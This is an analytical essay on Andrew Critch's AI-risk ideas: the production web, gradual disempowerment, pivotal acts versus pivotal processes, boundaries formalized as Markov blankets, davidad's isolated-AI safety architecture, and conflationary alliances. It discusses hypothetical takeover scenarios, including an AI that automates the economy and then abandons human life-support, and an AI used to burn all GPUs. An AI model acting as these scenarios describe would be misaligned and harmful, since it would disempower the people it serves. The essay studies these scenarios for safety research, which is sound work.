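Critch's work and cooperative AI research influenced each other. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) define the field as AI research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. The project did not begin with ARCHES, since they wrote their first draft in August 2019, before ARCHES appeared. In the December 2020 version, they mention ARCHES in a footnote as a recent safety agenda that partly emphasizes cooperation, list a technical paper Critch published in 2019, and thank him.

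Critch was making a similar case at the same time. His "Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety", published on 19 November 2020, compared research fields at length and stressed applications with many stakeholders and many systems. It contained no concrete extinction scenario, but he supplied one, the production web, four months later. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* he praised the paper by Dafoe's group for bringing together researchers working on existential risk and researchers studying how groups of learning agents behave, two groups that rarely overlapped.

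Dafoe and colleagues draw a distinction that roughly matches Critch's between single/single and multi/multi delegation. They describe alignment as a "vertical" problem, in which a machine should serve a clear principal. Cooperative AI concerns "horizontal" problems among several principals and takes their preferences as given. Their main examples, such as self-driving cars changing lanes in heavy traffic or governments preparing for a pandemic, are milder than Critch's. They also warn that agents can use cooperative skills to exclude or coerce others. Critch's production web is a good example, because its companies cooperate very well with each other and leave people out.

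Critch's 2019 paper belongs to open-source game theory, which studies programs that can read each other's code before they act. The check-in game between two companies is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting no matter what the other does. Dafoe and colleagues explain that a binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other side cooperates would solve it. Two programs that both follow this rule might seem stuck, since each has to know the other's choice before making its own.

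Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves this. If a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", then it can also prove S. Suppose each program searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. Let S be the statement that both cooperate. If S is provable, each program will find a proof and cooperate, which makes S true. The system can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S, and both programs cooperate. A program that always defects cannot exploit them, because no sound proof of its cooperation exists. The original argument assumes unlimited time to search for proofs, and Critch extended the theorem to programs with limited resources.

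Automated companies would be much harder to reason about. A neural network has no short program that a rival could use to prove how it will behave, and each company would also have to trust that the code it inspects is the code its rival runs. Critch later turned to video game environments and then to healthcare, and wrote that it had taken him most of the years from 2012 to 2021 to realize he should be building businesses.

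The two lines of research now share people as well as ideas. "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI", a 2025 report for the Cooperative AI Foundation by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, lists Jan Kulveit among its dozens of authors. Because there are so many, his name is only weak evidence that the report drew on the argument about gradual disempowerment, and even weaker evidence that it drew on Critch's work. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) cites both the report and work by Dafoe's group.

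### Surveys and later scenarios

Readers on internet forums took up the 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* more directly. Posts that link to it include a June 2021 survey on existential risk scenarios and a November 2022 literature review of threat models. The links don't necessarily indicate agreement, but they show that writers surveying AI risk soon took the post into account.

The production web was still in use in March 2026, when *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* presented it as a partial precedent, since each system in it is acceptable on its own while governance falls behind. The post asks why most stories about artificial superintelligence (ASI) assume that people respond sensibly. It describes moderately superhuman systems with openly bad goals, which succeed because governments ignore warnings or companies drop a safety technique that raises costs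 by 2%.

The comparison fits only part of Critch's story. Better judgment would prevent many of the failures in the 2026 post, but it would not by itself remove the competitive pressure on the boards in his story. The post therefore uses Critch's scenario but replaces much of his explanation.

### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios treat society as too passive. He discusses *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms accumulate until society collapses. He says feedback in both accounts only makes the danger worse. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organize and fight back. This could slow the process, reverse it or split the world into regions that adopt AI at different speeds. Expectations alone can have large effects, as when depositors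 ruin a sound bank because they believe it will fail. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a similar break in society caused by the expectation of advanced AI.

He is right that the gradual scenarios include little about organized opposition, but Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, boycotts, protest and regulation, and explain why each might lose force as AI replaces workers and strengthens surveillance. They also argue that a country which limits AI may fall behind one that doesn't. They don't closely examine resistance that begins early, while employers still need workers and governments still need taxpayers. The dispute is therefore mainly about timing, because unions and voters could do a great deal before most jobs are automated but much less afterwards.

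Resistance might not make the transition safer. Jedlička himself thinks social conflict could be among the most serious disruptions, and Critch and Russell's version of the production web allows for war between humanity and the automated companies.

Another objection came from a reader of Critch's 2024 post, who suggested that AI could help people agree that extinction was coming and on which policies would prevent it, and that a gradual process would leave years to use that help. This resembles Shulman's point that honest AI advisers would warn leaders of the danger. Kulveit and colleagues accept part of the objection, since they propose AI delegates that would argue for people's interests and keep pace with automated institutions.

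They deny that aligning individual systems would be enough, because each system could follow its instructions while the institutions around it gradually stopped serving human interests. A delegate also needs something to bargain with. Even an excellent lawyer can give only limited help to a client whom the other side no longer needs, unless the law still protects that client. The objection is strongest if people use AI advice to secure legal rights and a share of ownership before they lose their economic leverage.

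Labor statistics may give little warning of when that will happen. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before AI can do every task. If the model is right, good wages would not rule out the danger, and people would have the least reason to resist when they could do so most effectively. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose tracking AI's share of economic output separately from the shares of labor and capital.

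## Pivotal processes, boundaries and alliances built on ambiguous words

Some people who worry about AI have concluded that one laboratory should act on everyone's behalf, because a divided society may respond too late to a gradual danger. They call this a pivotal act, a single step by one actor that moves the world off a dangerous path. The best-known example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote of having an AI system burn all the world's GPUs, the chips that other AI systems run on. In the strictest usage, the step must still make a large positive difference a billion years later, so delaying AGI by a few years counts only if someone also has a plan for using those years.

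### One act or many

Critch objected to such plans in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He had heard dozens of people argue that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the first group to build it makes it safe but lets its rivals continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe version. They concluded that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the rivals' hardware. Critch accepted the premises, except that he would say "the world" lets the rivals continue, not "the group". He rejected the conclusion because it assumes that the group has to do everything itself. He argued that well before it has AGI, the group will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who can then help to regulate the technology.

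Critch also thinks the intention does harm long before anyone acts on it. A laboratory with such a plan has to hire people who will tolerate an attack on other companies, and those people will find it hard to work with the same companies in good faith. As the team grows, its members will start to suspect one another. Some will leave and talk, so rivals will learn that the laboratory is willing to invade their property. Fear will make the rivals race harder and take more risks. If the team gets a powerful system, it will feel pressure to use it before anyone can interfere.

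Critch wants humanity to develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, for example with a non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse, but he doesn't want AGI companies to plan them. His predictions about trust and racing are plausible, though he gives no historical cases to support them. They also apply to governments. If one country built pulse weapons alone, other countries would have much the same reasons for fear as an AGI company's rivals would.

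His alternative, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), is a pivotal process, in which many people and institutions together make the change that a pivotal act would make. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if some states and companies designed the emitters and others installed them in their own territories. Critch expects a pivotal process to be safer because it changes the world piece by piece, and easier because it causes less alarm, though he doesn't predict that humanity will manage it.

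Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how drastic an adequate step would be. Dividing the work among many institutions does not reduce the amount of monitoring needed. If each country controls the emitters on its own soil, nobody has to strike across a border. But if a country refuses, the others must either accept the gap or use force. Critch's example therefore makes a weak case for his idea, which might look better with a milder outcome.

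Yudkowsky and Critch agree that no action weak enough to be harmless could stop every other AGI project. Yudkowsky infers that someone may have to do something drastic, but Critch takes this as a reason why no single actor should try to stop the others.

In a separate debate on LessWrong, a critic went further than Critch and suggested dropping the term "pivotal act". The critic compared AI to a nuclear power plant, where heroic firefighters might prevent a disaster but most of the safety comes from layers of ordinary protection. A defender answered that we can't use general rules about heroism to decide whether the present case is an exception. AGI is a new kind of event, so the rarity of heroic rescues in the past is weak evidence about it. But that novelty also makes it harder to be confident that one laboratory's drastic plan would work the first time.

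Timing is a more serious problem for Critch, because many helpful measures together might end the danger too late or never. One reader of his first post noted that a shock such as COVID-19 can quickly change what politicians care about, letting people who have prepared get things done much faster. A pivotal process could therefore conceivably be quick, but only if the shock came early enough and left people able to respond. Another reader thought most supporters of pivotal acts simply doubted that global institutions would listen, and added that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. The disagreement is therefore more about whether governments can be persuaded than about logic.

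Critch's term "pivotal process" has circulated mainly among people who write about AI safety strategy. The latest post linking to his essay dates from April 2025, and none of the linking posts is titled as a treaty proposal. A 2023 explanation of one safety plan uses the term for something an AI model would accomplish, which blurs the contrast between one actor and many. An international agreement that ended the danger would fit Critch's definition whether or not its drafters used his term.

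### A place to walk away to

Critch objects to pivotal acts partly because they invade other people's property. Weeks after raising this objection, he began a series of posts about why such boundaries matter. He uses "boundary" as a technical term for what separates the inside of a living system from its environment and regulates what passes between them. His examples in *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022) include a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence, a firewall and a national border.

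He argues that utility theory and bargaining theory lack this concept. Utility theory represents a person's preferences with numbers, but its standard axioms allow anyone to replace each number *x* with *ax* + *b* for any positive *a*, so no outcome is naturally zero. Game theory has a related gap, because a huge range of outcomes can be stable when players meet repeatedly or can make commitments. Bargaining theory picks one of these outcomes with extra axioms, but its best-known solutions require a disagreement point, which is what each side gets if talks fail.

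Bargaining models often treat the disagreement point, the outcome if talks fail, as fixed. John Nash proposed one bargaining solution and recognized three years later that the disagreement point may depend on how people behave during the talks. For instance, if someone threatens you, you might call the police instead of going home. Critch suggests that boundaries keep the disagreement point fixed by giving each side a safe place to walk away to.

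Suppose Ana owns an orchard, Ben owns a juice press, and together they can earn 100. Without a deal, Ana can sell her fruit for 30 and Ben can rent out his press for 10. Nash's solution is the division that maximizes (Ana's share − 30) × (Ben's share − 10). The deal creates a gain of 60, which they split equally, so Ana gets 60 and Ben gets 40. Now suppose nothing protects the orchard, and Ben can destroy it, which would cost him 5.

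| | Ana without a deal | Ben without a deal | Gain from a deal | Ana's share | Ben's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Orchard protected** | 30 | 10 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| **Ben will destroy it if talks fail** | 0 | 5 | 95 | 47.5 | 52.5 |

If Ana believes the threat, Ben gains 12.5 without damaging any trees. She might threaten his press in return, and then the division would depend on who could do more damage. A fence that both sides respect prevents this contest.

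The fence doesn't help someone who has little behind it. If Ana's trees were bare, her fallback would be zero even though nobody had threatened her. Critch sees human extinction from AI as very much a question of whether boundaries hold, including those around bodies and territories. But even if they do, people can safely walk away from automated companies only if they can still feed themselves on their own.

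### Measuring what gets through

Critch gave boundaries a formal definition in October 2022. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a plainer retelling, begins with a human and an environment that each influence their own future, then looks at what lies between them. Critch divides the state of the whole world at time *t* into four parts:

- Vₜ, the "viscera", is the inside of the living system.
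- Aₜ, the active boundary, is the part of the boundary that the inside mainly controls, such as a person's muscles.
- Pₜ, the passive boundary, is the part that the environment mainly controls, such as the retinas.
- Eₜ is the environment.

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates two parts of the world, so that once you know the state of the blanket, one part gives you no further information about the other. Critch calls a boundary an approximate directed Markov blanket. It is directed because influence goes out through A and comes in through P, and approximate because some influence leaks around them. He measures the inward leak, or infiltration, as

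Infil(φ) = Agg I((Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁); Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

Here φ is a probability distribution over possible histories of the world. I(X; Y | Z) is conditional mutual information, the number of bits that Y reveals about X to someone who already knows Z. Agg combines the values for all moments, for instance by averaging them. The formula therefore asks how much the environment reveals about the system's next state beyond what the system's present state, including its senses, already reveals. A matching formula for exfiltration measures what leaks out:

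Exfil(φ) = Agg I((Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁); Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

Suppose an office network's firewall is its passive boundary, P. Every minute, someone outside flips a fair coin and sends the result to a computer inside by a hidden radio link. If the computer always copies the result, infiltration is one bit per minute. If the link reverses one result in ten at random, infiltration falls to about 0.53 bits per minute. If the results come through the firewall instead, infiltration is zero, because P already contains them when the computer reads them.

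A fraudulent email that comes through the firewall also counts as zero infiltration, so infiltration does not measure harm. Critch's definition also requires the boundary and viscera to make decisions together that keep the system going, according to a rule that takes the current V, A and P and gives probabilities for the next V and A. The rule can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. A message that destroys the system's ability to decide would break this condition even if it arrived through the senses, but a lie that persuades someone to hand over their savings would not.

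The choice of φ also matters, since a sandcastle has an excellent boundary if φ includes only calm days at low tide. The AI researcher Abram Demski doubts that a Markov blanket can easily follow something that moves if the variables describe small fixed regions of space and time, as reported in *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*. Critch allows V, A, P and E to be features of the world instead of regions, which may help, but someone still has to find the right features.

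In *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on*, the philosopher Nave (2022) argues that organisms constantly destroy and rebuild their boundaries, so they do not have stable Markov blankets. She was not writing about Critch, but his formalism applies the same four-way division at every moment, so he needs to answer her argument. Jan Kulveit, later a lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, pointed out that biologists and the neuroscientist Karl Friston already understood the importance of boundaries. Critch agreed, and said his claim was about fields such as economics and game theory.

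### A minimal standard for safe AI

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as davidad, made boundaries part of his Open Agency Architecture, a proposal for getting useful work from very powerful AI. The AI would stay isolated and produce plans for limited tasks. People would use only plans that verifiably met safety criteria, including not violating the natural boundaries of humans.

He relies on what he calls the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. It holds that people can identify a set of understandable warning signs in a model of the world, such that keeping them all near zero would make an existential catastrophe very unlikely, and that doing so is feasible. *Safety First* explains the hypothesis as a separation of two goals, avoiding terrible outcomes and getting everything we want. Dalrymple was optimistic about it largely because of work on boundaries by Critch and the mathematician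 Scott Garrabrant, according to a passage quoted in *Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality*. ("MVP" stands for minimum viable product, the simplest version of something that works.)

Dalrymple deliberately kept the standard modest, expecting it to protect people from violence and pandemics but not from cancer, which develops inside the boundary. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, an early 2024 dialogue, he agreed that clean air and water would probably need separate rules. The dialogue also mentions about £50 million of British government money for his wider plan over three years, and two workshops on boundaries. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* lists other researchers with related interests, including John Wentworth, who counts boundaries among the open problems in understanding agents. Boundaries seem to have had the most technical influence of Critch's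 three ideas from this period.

### Contact, consent and power

Many useful actions cross boundaries. A surgeon, for example, cuts through a patient's skin, and an AI that guards boundaries too strictly might stop the operation. Critch's account allows for crossings that respect a system's own decisions, as when two single-celled organisms both open up to exchange DNA. Dalrymple hoped that Critch could develop this into "boundary protocols" that account for consent, but couldn't yet see how to fill in the mathematics. It also isn't always obvious where a boundary lies. Another reader asked when a fetus gets its own boundary, and how much alcohol one person can serve another before violating a boundary.

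The comments on the compilation include a harder case, in which an AI system automates the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining the machines that keep them alive. Everyone dies, although the system has crossed nobody's boundary. The compilation's author replied that if the system had promised to support people, stopping would be theft. But then the promise, rather than the boundary, protects people. This case is close to the danger that worries Critch most, so a standard based only on boundaries would miss much of that danger. Dalrymple's most ambitious aim, to forbid excluding humans from cooperation, addresses the problem more directly, though he said he had not thought much about how to achieve it.

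Political philosophers have debated similar questions for decades. A commenter on a related post advised enthusiasts to read the libertarian tradition, including Robert Nozick's work from the 1970s, before reinventing it. On a non-interference view, people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. In the republican tradition, people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will, a condition called non-domination. A slave whose master never gives an order is still dominated, despite the lack of interference. Similarly, a prepotent AI system that left everyone alone could satisfy Critch's boundary measures but would still dominate humanity, because nobody could stop it if it changed course. Philosophers had already identified this important problem, though they did not offer a way to measure boundaries, as Critch does.

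### Words that hold groups together

Critch uses "conflationary alliance" to mean a group held together by a shared word that its members use in different senses without noticing. He introduced the term in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023). A vague word attracts people who value any of the things it might mean, so the confusion makes the group larger. Defining the word could split the group, so groups that resist definition tend to last longer. Some resist on purpose, but groups can also do so out of habit.

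Critch's evidence came from informal conversations, usually one to three hours long, with dozens of people between 2008 and 2018. Most were academics in cognitive science, AI and mathematics. He asked them whether they were conscious and how they could tell, then asked them to describe what they had noticed. When they answered with words such as "awareness" or "experience", he asked them to describe the structure of the process instead, in enough detail to help him check for it in another mind.

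Critch took few notes and later reconstructed about thirty conversations from memory. They yielded seventeen meanings of "consciousness", none of which he remembered hearing from more than about three people. The meanings included the mind's ability to examine itself, a sense of purpose, pleasure and pain, being awake, and knowing where one's limbs are. Nearly everyone valued whatever they had described. When Critch told people about the other answers, more than 80% seemed surprised. He concluded that people use "consciousness" for whichever inner experiences they value for their own sake, which would explain why they agree that it matters but disagree about what it is.

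Readers objected that Critch may have produced the disagreement himself by steering people away from "experience" and "awareness", the simplest words for what most people mean by consciousness. One reader compared this to asking about the moving parts of a refrigerator. People would give different answers but all mean the same appliance. Critch replied that consciousness is almost certainly a physical process, so it was fair to ask about its structure. He added that the answers were coherent and seemed to describe real processes.

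That reply doesn't settle the matter, because people can describe different real processes while trying to explain the same thing. Their surprise doesn't settle it either, because a rival theory can be as surprising as a rival meaning. Critch could have asked those who mentioned sensing their limbs whether a patient who had lost that sense, but could still see, think and feel pain, would be conscious. Anyone who said yes had probably given a theory or an example rather than a definition. One reviewer rejected the method but found the idea of a conflationary alliance valuable and likely to apply to consciousness.

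On *Conflationary Alliances*, the index page for a planned series, Critch suggests that the same may be true of "safety", "alignment" and "interpretability". He says he tries not to build such alliances unless he can openly acknowledge that people mean different things by the same word. In 2024 he warned technical researchers that people would try to recruit them by blurring terms such as "technical safety" and "existential safety". The two differ because a technique that makes a model more obedient can also help someone build a dangerous model.

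*The Problem With the Word ‘Alignment’* separately argues that the word covers at least six problems, from preventing a takeover by AI agents to making AI good at the tasks people give it. The list supports Critch's claim that the word is ambiguous. It is weaker evidence that the ambiguity holds a group together, because people can knowingly share a vague word to work together. Critch accepts that broad coalitions don't have to depend on confusion, and he gives no example of one that split after someone clarified its central term.
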